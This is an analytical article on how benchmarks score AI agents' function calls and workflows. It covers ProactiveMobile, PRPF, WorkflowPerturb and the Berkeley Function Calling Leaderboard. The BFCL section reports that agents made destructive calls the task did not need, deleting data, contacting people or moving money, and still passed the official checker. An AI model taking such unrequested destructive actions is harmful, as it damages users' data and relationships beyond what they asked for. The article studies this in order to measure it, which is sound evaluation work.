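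The false trigger rate has a related problem. By its definition, every model should be scored on the same set of no-action tasks, but in results from an earlier version of the paper, o1 and GPT-4o cannot have had the same denominator. Those results cover 64 tasks from two scenarios that were absent from the training data, delivery services and smart homes. The false trigger rate was 3.57% for o1, which with at most 64 tasks can only be 1 out of 28 or 2 out of 56. It was 52.63% for GPT-4o, which requires a total of 19, 38 or 57.

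This is probably because some tasks accept either silence or an action. If the agent stays silent on such a task, its output matches the empty answer, and the task may count in the denominator as one where no action was due. If the agent acts, the closest answer may be a function sequence, which would exclude the task from the denominator. A quiet agent would then lower its rate both by making fewer unwanted suggestions and by enlarging the denominator.

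### The currency-exchange case

An example from the paper shows how much the verdict depends on the metric. A 25-year-old photography enthusiast in Sydney has items waiting in an Amazon shopping cart and is looking up the exchange rate between US and Australian dollars. The user often buys from American shops and prefers the payment app Wise because of its low fees. GPT-5 and o1 recommended nothing. The accepted answer and the fine-tuned Qwen model's output both call a single function, `bank_service_assistance`, with these parameters:

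| Parameter | Accepted answer | Fine-tuned Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| `bank_name` | Wise | Wise |
| `service_type` | foreign exchange service | foreign exchange service |
| `location_constraint` | empty | global |
| `tasks` | check exchange rate | missing |

The Qwen model's output scores 1 on both name match and F1 when function names are compared, while GPT-5 and o1 score 0 on both. Two of the Qwen output's four parameter values agree with the accepted answer, so it would score 0.5 on parameters under partial credit and fail an exact match.

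Nobody ran the call, so its effect is unknown. If the software requires `tasks`, the call might stop with an error or open Wise and do nothing more. If `tasks` is optional and the exchange page shows the rate anyway, the missing value makes no difference to the user. "Global" could also be harmless for an online service. Kong and colleagues do not report the judge's verdict on this output.

The accepted answer is also flawed. The written suggestion it came from was to open Wise, check the rate and complete the payment, but the function call mentions only the rate. The call is more precise than the written suggestion, but it leaves out the payment, which is the step that would have saved the user the most effort.

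GPT-5 and o1 were also arguably right to suggest nothing. The user was already looking up an exchange rate, so an offer to check one might be of little help. The argument that they should have made a suggestion would be stronger if the accepted call had included the payment.

### Writing the suggestion first

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model to produce its answers in different formats and compared the results.

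| Output format | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 9.18% | 93.16% |
| Written recommendation, then functions | 20.82% | 13.76% |
| Reasoning, written recommendation, then functions | 8.02% | 2.06% |

Adding a written recommendation more than doubled the success rate and greatly reduced unwanted suggestions. An earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern, with a success rate of 8.44% and an unwanted suggestion rate of 100% for functions alone. Reasoning alone evidently did not solve the problem, since a model in that version that wrote out its reasoning but no recommendation made suggestions in 99.89% of the cases where it should have made none.

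Kong and colleagues conclude that putting the intent into words helps the model reason and is indispensable for learning when not to act. The output format could explain the second effect more simply. A model trained with written recommendations learns to write "No recommendation" before an empty list, while a model trained on functions alone learns only from the empty list. Adding a `no_action` function to the pool would test this, because it would give the functions-only model an explicit way to decline.

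In the earlier version, success with written recommendations rose from 5.31% to 24.29% on text tasks, but only from 11.57% to 14.03% on screenshot tasks. Silence is often correct on text tasks, so part of the improvement may come from correct silences that counted as successes.

Either way, the experiment weakens the case for choosing between sentences and function calls. Users also need a sentence, since most would want to know what their phone is about to do before they approve it. ProactiveMobile's formal task definition includes the written intent, but its scoring compares only the functions.

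### How objective is the score?

Kong and colleagues say that requiring functions turns "a subjective text-matching problem into an objective, structured task". The task is structured, so a program can easily detect an unknown function name or a missing required parameter, and readers can see exactly which value is wrong. The claim that it is objective is weaker.

The paper's introduction describes the success rate as exact matching of function sequences, but an LLM judge determines what counts as a match. The success rate therefore depends on the judge model and its instructions, as FingerTip's does. Name accuracy doesn't depend on a judge, so anyone can recompute it from the outputs and get the same number.

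Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to create the benchmark's situations, proposed possible intents, reviewed the resulting tasks and was one of the models tested. This could favour models that make similar choices, although Gemini's own success rate of 9.62% shows no obvious advantage.

ProactiveMobile's function pool describes what each function does and which parameters it takes, but the scoring does not run the calls on a phone or in a simulator. A taxi booking can therefore pass even if the address does not exist or the user has no account with the taxi company. Part of the criticism of FingerTip 20K applies here too, since only a test in a working environment would show whether a call succeeds.

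The references also contain judgement calls. The description of `book_transport` lists two similar functions, `search_transport` and `plan_route_and_navigate`. All three could help someone about to travel. Which of them passes depends on how the models phrased the intent, how Claude translated it and whether the reviewers objected.

The definition of "correct" also seems to have changed while the benchmark was being built. Kong and colleagues assigned tasks to the easiest level if at least four out of five models solved them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the five. On each easy task, at least one of those two must have succeeded, so their success rates at that level should add up to at least 100%. In the earlier version, they are 16.18% and 9.55%. The difficulty levels must come from a different run, different instructions or a different definition of success.

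Function-call scoring works worst for useful advice that needs no function. Claude, which translated the written intents, was instructed to return an empty list if no function fitted, and the dataset also uses an empty list for "no recommendation". Advice to leave early because a road is closed would therefore have the same reference as making no suggestion. An agent that turned this advice into a reminder could be marked as a false trigger, even if the user would have welcomed it. Few such cases probably remain in the dataset, because the automatic review was also instructed to reject suggestions that only advise the user and to ask for specific actions on the phone instead. This restriction is reasonable for testing agents that operate phones, but it means that the score does not cover everything a good assistant might say.

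It is also unclear how much the score depends on understanding the particular user. Removing the user profile raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's success rate from 20.82% to 21.18%, and removing the recent actions raised it to 22.19%. For o1, removing any one of the four types of information lowered the rate by at most 1.5 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the types of information, which is plausible, since a notification and a recent action can both reveal the same plan. But a model can then do about as well on this benchmark without the user profile or without the recent actions.

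### Deciding whether to act before deciding what to do

*Perceive Before Reasoning*, first published in June 2026 by a team that includes Kong and others from Xiaomi, separates the two decisions with a two-stage system called PRPF.

1. A small model with about 0.1 billion parameters estimates the probability that a suggestion is due. Below 0.78, the system stays silent and the process ends.
2. Otherwise, the small model picks the five most likely of 14 scenarios, such as shopping or transport. This reduces the pool from 63 functions to 20 or fewer on average. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, then chooses the functions and parameters. It can still decide to stay silent.

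The developers required the small model to let through at least 90% of the situations that needed a suggestion, then chose the threshold that blocked the most situations that did not. On the test set, the model let through 2,171 of the 2,410 tasks that needed a suggestion and blocked 1,081 of the 1,250 that did not. A phone maker more worried about interruptions could raise the threshold, but the model would then block more of the situations that needed a suggestion.

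PRPF reached a success rate of 41.15% and a false trigger rate of 7.21%, compared with 20.82% and 13.76% for the original fine-tuned Qwen model. It also used 69.3% less computation, because the large model runs less often and processes a shorter list of functions.

The doubling of the success rate overstates the benefit of the two-stage design. PRPF uses a newer base model, which reaches a success rate of 34.56% and a false trigger rate of 13.49% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the developers removed only the small model from PRPF, the success rate fell to 38.33% and the false trigger rate rose to 10.38%. By that comparison, the first stage raises the success rate by about three percentage points and lowers the false trigger rate by about the same amount.

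The two papers also appear to count silence differently. PRPF succeeded in 65.15% of text tasks, about 1,191, but only 593 text tasks reached the large model, so at least 598 of the successes were silences. When the developers put the small model in front of the original Qwen model, its success rate on text tasks rose from 26.04% to 62.20%, a gain of about 661 tasks. The original model's false trigger rate on text tasks was 8.51%, so preventing unwanted suggestions can explain at most 156 of those tasks. A shorter list of functions is unlikely to explain the rest, since removing that feature from PRPF lowers its score by less than one point. The most likely explanation is that the new evaluation gives credit for silences that the old one did not count.

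The improvement on screenshot tasks was much smaller. The small model silenced the system in only 85 of the 1,832 tasks, and PRPF's success rate was 17.19%, compared with 15.61% for the original model. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than both, at 18.40%, without any training on the benchmark. Every system in the comparison had difficulty choosing the right action from screenshots.

Function names do allow failures to be sorted in a way that a similarity score could not. PRPF failed to match the expected names in 1,647 tasks. In 889 of these it made no suggestion when one was due, including 200 in which the small model had blocked the task. In another 124 it made an unwanted suggestion. In 305 tasks it chose functions that shared nothing with the closest accepted answer, which usually means it misidentified what the user needed. It left out steps in 154 tasks and added unnecessary ones in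 80. In 56 tasks it named the right functions in the wrong order, though some of those sequences may have worked just as well.

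## WorkflowPerturb: how each metric reacts to known damage

When two metrics disagree about a phone assistant's suggestions, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows in advance how good each suggestion is. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing metrics on deliberately introduced errors. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, took 4,973 workflows it considered correct, altered them by set amounts, and measured how far seven scores fell.

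A workflow here is a set of steps written in plain language, with links showing which steps must come before which. It has the structure of a function sequence, but each step is a sentence. A typical household example has six steps:

1. Go to where the potato is.
2. Take the potato.
3. Go to the fridge.
4. Cool the potato with the fridge.
5. Go to the garbage can.
6. Put the potato in the garbage can.

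The experiment grew out of LLEXUS, a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling technical incidents. An engineer approves each workflow before use. When a new model or prompt produces a different version, someone has to decide whether it is equivalent to the approved one. Engineers cannot reread every version, and Kanda and colleagues found that existing scores helped little because a drop from 0.90 to 0.84 could reflect either new phrasing or a lost step.

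### Planting the errors

The workflows come from WorFBench, a benchmark that Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*. They collected tasks from existing datasets and had GPT-4 write many of the steps and the links between them. People checked the test set, but WorkflowPerturb uses the training set, which was filtered only by software. Mistakes in the original workflows matter little here because WorkflowPerturb compares each altered version with its own original.

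The narrow range of tasks matters more. How-to articles from WikiHow and household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, supply 86% of the workflows. Kanda and colleagues kept only workflows with at least five steps. The median workflow has six, and only 13 workflows have 20 or more.

Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then altered each workflow in three ways:

- **Deletion** removes steps.
- **Merging** combines steps, so that "locate the mug in the kitchen" and "pick up the mug" become one.
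- **Rewording** changes the description but not the meaning, for example from "find the remote control" to "locate the remote control device".

Each alteration affects 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, which gives nine versions of every workflow and 44,757 in total. A program checked the number of changes, and the researchers inspected 90 versions by hand, all from WikiHow. Of these, 89 followed the instructions. The exception was a merge that omitted the step of handing a parcel to UPS. Only 30 of the 90 were rewordings, so the assumption that rewording is harmless depends largely on GPT-4o having followed its instructions.

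The percentages are approximate because the number of altered steps is rounded up. A six-step workflow loses one, two or three steps, which is 17%, 33% or 50% of it. The percentages also measure the size of the edit rather than the harm it does. Deleting "go to the fridge" and deleting "cool the potato" both count as 10%, but an agent can probably infer the first instruction from the next step, whereas without the second it will throw away a warm potato.

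### The seven scores

- **BLEU** measures how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference. It lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.
- **GLEU** counts the same sequences but takes the lower of precision and recall, as *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) defines it.
- **BERTScore** compares embeddings of individual words in their context. Kanda and colleagues compare the first step with the first step, the second with the second, and so on.
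- **Chain F1** matches steps by meaning and finds the largest number of matched steps, l, that are in the reference order. With p steps in the output and g in the reference, the score is 2l / (p + g).
- **Graph F1** finds the largest group of matched steps, k, that have the same links among them in both workflows. The score is 2k / (p + g).
- **Kendall's τ** (tau) compares the order of every pair of matched steps. If C pairs are in the same order in both workflows, D pairs are reversed and there are n matched steps, τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2). It ranges from −1 to 1.
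- **The LLM judge** is GPT-4o, which grades each workflow from 0 to 5 against written criteria. The researchers average three grades and divide by 5.

Qiao and colleagues introduced Chain F1 and Graph F1 in this form for WorFBench, and later work such as *ComfyUI-R1* (2025) has reused them. In one WorFBench example, a user asks for three unrelated things: a check of an access log, a library's network policy and figures for a publicity campaign. The model o1 listed all three steps correctly but made the second and third wait for the first. Chain F1 is 1 because the order is acceptable. Graph F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, because only the last two steps have the same links in o1's workflow as in the reference. The workflow would still do everything the user asked, but more slowly than necessary.

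### Lost steps and new wording

The table gives the average scores at 10%, 30% and 50%.

| Score | Deletion | Merging | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.79 / 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.66 / 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Chain F1 | 0.90 / 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.66 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.85 |
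| Graph F1 | 0.90 / 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.66 / 0.45 | 0.97 / 0.91 / 0.85 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.46 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| LLM judge | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

A useful score would rank every harmless rewording above every workflow with missing steps. Even when scores are averaged, only Kendall's τ and the judge do this. BLEU averages 0.79 for workflows missing about one step, but 0.66 for complete workflows with 30% of their steps reworded. Chain F1 and Graph F1 do better, but they still score the heaviest rewording (0.85) below the lightest deletion (0.90).

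Deleting steps lowers BLEU mostly through its penalty for short outputs. The remaining steps are copied from the original, so nearly all their word sequences still match. If a workflow loses half its words, the penalty alone multiplies the score by e⁻¹, or 0.37. The measured average score was 0.29.

Kanda and colleagues summarise each row with a sensitivity, the average fall in score per unit of severity:

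sensitivity = (score at 10% − score at 50%) / 0.4

WorkflowPerturb sets the ideal score at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for deletion and merging, and at 1 for any amount of rewording. The ideal sensitivity is therefore 1 for deletion and merging, and 0 for rewording.

| Alteration | BLEU | GLEU | BERTScore | Chain F1 | Graph F1 | Kendall's τ | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.23 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
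| Merging | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| Rewording | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The judge's apparently good sensitivity to deletion comes almost entirely from the fall in its scores between 10% and 30%. The judge hardly separates workflows missing 30% of their steps from those missing half. The grading criteria probably explain this, since a workflow that omits "several key steps" gets a 2, or 0.4 on the converted scale, whether it lacks two steps or three.

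The judge's near-perfect scores for rewording also call for some caution, because GPT-4o wrote most of the rewordings and then judged them. If it changed a phrase's meaning by mistake when rewording, it could easily miss the change when judging.

The published Kendall's τ values do not match the paper's formula. Deleting steps leaves the others in their original order, so no pair is reversed and τ should stay at 1. The reported values of 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44 are close to the share of steps that remain, which is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 for a five-step workflow and 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50 for a six-step one. The program apparently penalises missing steps, although the paper's definition does not. Merging neighbouring steps doesn't reverse any pairs either, yet τ falls to 0.17. Anyone who applies the standard formula should expect much higher values.

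### Why BERTScore rises when more steps are missing

BERTScore is the least sensitive metric to both deletion and merging. Under deletion, it falls from 0.81 to 0.68 and then rises to 0.72. This happens because the program compares only as many steps as the altered workflow has. If the altered workflow has three steps, the program compares them with the first three steps of the original and ignores the rest.

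Suppose the potato workflow loses its last three steps. The remaining three are identical to the first three of the original, so BERTScore is 1, even though the potato is never cooled or thrown away. If the workflow loses only its first step, the score is lower because every remaining step is compared with the wrong one. For example, "take the potato" is compared with "go to where the potato is".

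Deleting more steps shortens the comparison, from an average of 5.5 steps at the 10% level to 3.0 at the 50% level. A step moves only if a step before it is deleted, so the earliest steps are the least likely to have moved. Among the workflows with half their steps deleted, those with one or two steps left to compare averaged 0.78, and those with six or more averaged 0.58.

The same pairing may explain why BERTScore is so low for merged steps, though Kanda and colleagues suggest the reason is that embeddings are sensitive to broader descriptions. If the first two steps are merged, every later step is compared with the wrong step. The sample merge in GPT-4o's instructions combines the first two steps, while the sample deletion removes the last one. GPT-4o may have imitated both, which would lower BERTScore for merging and raise it for deletion.

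This case also shows a weakness of the sensitivity measure. Merging 10% of the steps already reduces BERTScore to 0.41, but the formula starts at 10%, so it leaves out that first drop. BERTScore's sensitivity of 0.23 therefore shows only that merging more steps changes the score little.

### Structural scores still depend on wording

Chain F1 and Graph F1 follow deletions closely. If all remaining steps match, Chain F1 depends only on the workflow's length and the number of missing steps. A six-step workflow that loses one, two or three steps scores 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67, and a five-step workflow scores 0.89, 0.75 or 0.57. The measured averages of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61 fall between the scores for these two lengths.

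Before either score is computed, a program matches corresponding steps. It embeds every step with a sentence-embedding model, finds the best one-to-one pairing, and discards pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8. If rewording a step pushes its similarity below this threshold, the step is treated as absent even though it is still in the workflow.

Rewording does not change the number of steps or the links, so a purely structural score would stay at 1. But Graph F1 fell below 1 for 19.55% of the reworded workflows at the 10% level, 42.47% at 30% and 59.18% at 50%. The lowest scores at the three levels were 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27.

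Rewording a step lowers Chain F1 more than deleting it if the reworded step fails to match. If one of six steps is deleted, the remaining five all match and the score is 10 / (5 + 6), or 0.91. If the step is reworded and doesn't match, the output still has six steps and the score is 10 / (6 + 6), or 0.83, because the unmatched step counts as both a missing step and an unwanted one.

Qiao and colleagues use the same embedding model with a threshold of 0.6, so a rewording with a similarity of 0.7 would match in WorFBench but not in WorkflowPerturb. Their scores are therefore not comparable, even when both are called Graph F1. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false failures but also let more wrong steps match, since embeddings often place opposite instructions close together. Kanda and colleagues did not test other thresholds.

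Graph F1 should also be stricter than Chain F1 when a step is deleted from the middle. If step 3 is deleted and step 2 then leads directly to step 4, the new workflow has a link that the original lacks. One of those two steps has to be left out of the common group, so Graph F1 falls to 8/11, or 0.73, while Chain F1 stays at 0.91. But the two scores have identical averages under deletion. That would make sense if most deletions were at the ends, since deleting the first or last step creates no new link, but the paper does not report where they were.

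The later graph score in *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this strictness by comparing which steps can be reached from which. A direct link from step 2 to step 4 therefore matches a path from step 2 to step 4 through step 3.

### Is a merged step an error?

Kanda and colleagues assign merged workflows the same falling target scores as workflows with missing steps, because they want each step to correspond to one tool and a merged step may need two. This makes sense for a system like LLEXUS, which runs its steps automatically. For a person, or for an agent that can plan its own actions, "locate the mug in the kitchen and pick it up" works as well as two separate steps. A low score can therefore be a correct warning or a false failure, depending on who or what carries out the workflow.

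The judge scores merging almost as low as deletion, with 0.65, 0.41 and 0.37 compared with 0.64, 0.36 and 0.32. Its instructions tell it to match the steps in the two workflows and look for missing ones, which probably leads it to count a merged step as missing. BLEU and GLEU fall less for merging than for deletion, because most of the original words remain. The paper's text states the opposite, but its table shows BLEU at 0.51 for the heaviest merging and 0.29 for the heaviest deletion.

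### Turning scores into alarms

Kanda and colleagues also propose thresholds for sending a new workflow to an engineer for review. To detect missing steps, they recommend an alarm when Graph F1 or Chain F1 falls below 0.75. This alarm flags 58.4% of the workflows with 30% of their steps deleted. A six-step workflow, one of the most common sizes, still scores 0.80 after losing two steps if everything else matches, so the alarm misses it. The alarm also flags 21.5% of the workflows in which half the steps were only reworded.

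An alarm that triggers when BLEU or GLEU falls below 0.70 catches more deletions but can't distinguish them from rewording. It flags 92.2% of workflows at the 30% deletion level and 91.8% at the 50% rewording level. WorkflowPerturb recommends the alarm only for detecting changed descriptions, with BERTScore as a second check to reduce false alarms.

WorkflowPerturb's alarm for merged steps, a Kendall's τ below 0.65, detects missing steps better than the alarm the paper recommends for that purpose. It flags 70.5% of workflows at the 30% deletion level and only 1.7% at the heaviest rewording level. This result depends on the unexplained penalty in the paper's version of τ, since the standard formula would leave τ at 1 for a pure deletion.

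Thresholds also have to allow for ordinary variation. Xu and colleagues generated workflows repeatedly from unchanged instructions and compared their structure. The average similarity was 0.60 for the generator AFlow and 0.81 for ScoreFlow, where 1 means the same structure every time. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the averages to 0.49 and 0.73. Their workflows and graph score differ from those in WorkflowPerturb, so the 0.75 threshold does not apply directly to these results. Still, they show that a low score can result from a different plan rather than a worse one.

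The benchmark makes missing steps unusually easy to find. Deletion always reduces the number of steps and rewording never does, so a program that only counted steps could tell the two apart in all but a small number of faulty versions. Counting steps would not work on newly generated workflows, which can differ in length and still be correct. Kanda and colleagues did not test added steps, reversed steps or the wrong tool. They also did not run any workflows, because no shared test environment covers such different tasks. The scores therefore cannot be compared with how often each altered workflow would have failed.

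## The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: matching calls to a reference

Scores in WorkflowPerturb can fall when someone rewords a step, because each step is a sentence. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) largely avoids this problem by requiring actual function calls, which a program can compare part by part. BFCL comes from Gorilla, a University of California, Berkeley project that also trains models to call functions. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes the leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls.

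In the basic tasks, the agent receives a request in plain language and the definitions of one or more functions, and answers with calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) distinguishes four categories:

- Simple tasks offer one function and need one call.
- Multiple tasks offer several functions and need one call, so the agent has to pick the right function.
- Parallel tasks need several calls to the same function.
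- Parallel-multiple tasks offer several functions and need several calls.

No call in these categories depends on the result of another.

### How the checker compares a call

The checker converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from code. The tree contains the function's name and each parameter with its value. Spacing and the order of named parameters make no difference after this step.

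Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, describe a BFCL task in which a user wants to know the sales tax on purchases of $30.45 in Chicago, $52.33 in Sacramento and $11.23 in Portland. The available function is `calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount, city, state)`, so the agent should call it three times. BFCL's references list the acceptable values for each parameter. Suppose the list for the Chicago call is this:

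| Parameter | Type | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| `purchase_amount` | decimal number | 30.45 |
| `city` | text | "Chicago", "CHI" |
| `state` | text | "Illinois", "IL" |

The agent's first call is `calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount=30.45, city="Chicago", state="Illinois")`. The checks run as follows.

1. The output must contain the right number of calls, which is three here.
2. The function name must match. The *bfcl guide*, a programmer's notes on the benchmark, explains that the checker tolerates an underscore in place of a dot, because some model providers rename functions that way automatically.
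3. Every required parameter must be present, and the call must not contain parameters that the function lacks.
4. Each value must have the right type. A whole number can stand in for a decimal.
5. Each value must be in its list of accepted values.

The call passes, and it would also pass with "IL" instead of "Illinois". It would fail with the older abbreviation "Ill.", even if the tax function accepted all three.

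For parallel calls, the checker pairs each reference call with a matching call in the output. *UniACE* (2026), which has an LLM judge apply BFCL's rules, states that the order doesn't matter but the number of calls must match exactly. The agent can therefore start with Portland, but if it calculates the Chicago tax twice, the whole task fails, even though the extra calculation changes nothing. There is no partial credit, so one wrong call out of three also fails the task.

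A failed task can contain several errors, but published error counts may show only one of them. *Live API-Bench* (2025) reuses BFCL's error-analysis program, which checks for errors in a fixed order, with wrong values last, and records only the first one it finds. A call with both a wrong name and a wrong value therefore counts only as a naming error, so these counts understate how often agents get values wrong.

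### From syntax matching to simulated services

The leaderboard grew out of Gorilla's own models. According to Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post about a joint project with Berkeley, the Gorilla team could not find an open model in 2022 that reliably called unfamiliar functions, so they trained one and then needed a way to measure it. The leaderboard was public by March 2024, and Willison (2024), in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, noted that Gorilla's was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten.

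| Version | Date | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By March 2024 | Single-turn tasks, scored by syntax matching or by running the calls |
| 2 | August 2024 | Functions and requests from companies and open-source contributors |
| 3 | September 2024 | Conversations with several turns, in simulated services |
| 4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to the required output format |

Version 4 is still current. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the software's download page, lists a release from March 2026.

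Some early categories ran the calls, so they could accept answers that syntax matching rejects. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a UK government collection of benchmarks, gives an example from one of these categories. A die lands on six 60% of the time, and the user wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. An agent could request the probability of five sixes at 60% each or of 15 non-sixes at 40% each. Both calls return about 0.0013, but a syntax checker with only the first call in its reference would reject the second.

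Some of these categories called real web services, which made them harder to maintain. Users needed keys for the outside services, according to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a manual for running the benchmark. In January 2025, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* listed a change that skips the executable categories when those keys are missing, and another that updates the reference answers for web services. Gorilla's later release notes list "Retire Executable Categories from Leaderboard" without giving a reason. The most likely reasons are the need for keys and the changing answers.

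Version 4 again depends partly on outside services. Its web-search tasks use SerpAPI, a commercial search service that users need a key for.

### Two checks after every turn

The multi-turn tasks run the agent's calls in simulated services that come with the benchmark, so no outside provider can change the answers. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how the checker works, based on a reading of its code. The tasks consist of 200 conversations, each in four variants. The eight services have 128 functions in total and include a file system, a messaging app, a travel agency and a trading account.

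The first variant is the basic conversation. The second leaves out a function the agent needs, and the third leaves out a piece of information. In both, the missing item arrives in a later turn. The fourth adds a large amount of irrelevant data.

After each user turn, the checker runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

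- **State:** the publicly visible data are the same in both copies.
- **Responses:** every result that the reference calls returned in that turn also appears among the agent's results so far, in any order.

The response check covers requests that don't change any state. If a user asks for a share price, an agent that never looks it up still leaves the trading account in the right state, so a state check alone would miss the failure.

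A conversation passes only if every turn passes, but agents can recover from mistakes within a turn. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, 17.5% of the turns that Kimi-K2.5 got right included at least one failed call. The code's check on the order of calls is switched off.

An agent can make extra calls and still pass if the final data are right and the reference results all appear. For example, it can delete a file and recreate it. The state comparison also ignores private data such as the file system's current directory, so moving to the wrong folder doesn't affect the score unless a later call exposes the mistake.

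### Scores in November 2026

Kovalenko and Redchych published new multi-turn scores on 4 November 2026, using the March 2026 release. They also computed a stricter score, under which a conversation passed only if it satisfied BFCL's checker, made no destructive call that was missing from the reference, and did not repeat any write that has a further effect each time it runs. Destructive calls include those that delete data, contact other people or move money.

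| Model | Basic conversations | Average of four variants | Basic, stricter score | Average, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% | 53.6% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 58.1% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 64.9% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 49.1% | 54.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 41.4% | 46.5% | 36.1% |

The most capable current models are missing because the team had only $100 for paid models. They estimated that one run of Claude Fable 5.1 would cost $193.

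Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model specialised in function calling, leads on the official score, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtakes it on the stricter one. On the basic conversations, the small model made 48 destructive calls that were not in the reference, compared with 17 for Sonnet. The definition of "destructive" was broad, since a function counted if any of the four annotators, two human and two AI, judged it so. Narrower definitions changed the number of such calls considerably, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B still lost at least 14 points on the basic conversations.

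The simulated data ended up correct in these conversations, so some of the extra calls may have done no lasting harm. But if an agent using a real service sends a message and then deletes it, the recipient may already have read it.

Scores on single-turn tasks are higher. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-chat on 2,351 of them in 2026, and BFCL's checker passed 84.1%.

### Right calls that the syntax checker rejects

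Agarwal and colleagues were building a system that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly. To train it, they needed to know which models got which calls right. They ran BFCL's checker on BFCL and four other datasets, studied the calls it rejected, and wrote a revised version of the checker.

| Agent's output | Reference | Why BFCL's checker rejects it | Revised rule |
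|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords "haunted house", "mystery" | The same keywords in reverse | It compares lists in order | Ignore the order |
| `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0`, where 0 is the default | It treats `page` as missing | Read default values from the function's description |
| "15 June" | "15th June" | The texts differ | Accept multi-word text with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 |
| Login details grouped by service | Identical | It does not recognise the type "object" and stops with an error | Recognise the type and compare each level |
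| Three lists of numbers inside a list | Identical | It reads the inner lists as alternative answers | Use the function's definition to tell which is meant |
| A list of courses with grades | The same courses in another order | It stops at the type "object" | Compare each course and ignore their order |

The omitted `page` is the clearest false failure, since both calls do the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues write that the checker ignores only capitalisation when comparing text, while the *bfcl guide* describes it as also ignoring spaces and common punctuation. "15 June" fails under either description.

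On BFCL's own single-turn tasks, the revised checker accepted 67 outputs that the original had rejected and rejected 6 that the original had accepted. This raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. The original checker had rejected about 373 outputs, so by the revised standard nearly one in five of those rejections was wrong.

The effect on other datasets was far larger. GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 44.0% to 88.5% on Glaive, from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K and from 0% to 53.2% on ConFETTI. Much of this probably comes from differences in file format rather than excessive strictness. BFCL's own files use the type name "dict" where most others use "object", so the crash on "object" mainly affects people who reuse the checker on other datasets. They should first test it on answers known to be right.

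The revised checker can make mistakes too. Ignoring the order of a list is right for search keywords but wrong for a pair of map coordinates or the stops on a route. The cosine rule also brings back text similarity, so it could accept a text that means the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues checked their version with software tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge, but they did not separately confirm each of the 67 corrections it produced.

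### Valid paths that the multi-turn checker rejects

The multi-turn checker allows different routes to the same state, but it still fails some correct outputs. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed conversations from version 4 while testing their tool-calling system of the same name. Three annotators spent about 89 hours looking for outputs that reached the right result by another route, differed only in formatting or included setup steps that the reference left out.

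One user wanted to see a recently filed support ticket. The reference called `get_ticket` for ticket 1, and the agent called `get_user_tickets`, which returned all the user's tickets, including that one. In another case, the reference searched the folder ResearchDocs for "draft", while the agent first moved into the folder and then searched the same files.

A third request was for a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The reference used the airport codes LAX and JFK without looking them up. The agent looked up both codes, checked the price, logged in and booked. Bhat and colleagues consider the lookups and the login necessary setup. The login is harder to justify, because the user had already supplied an access token.

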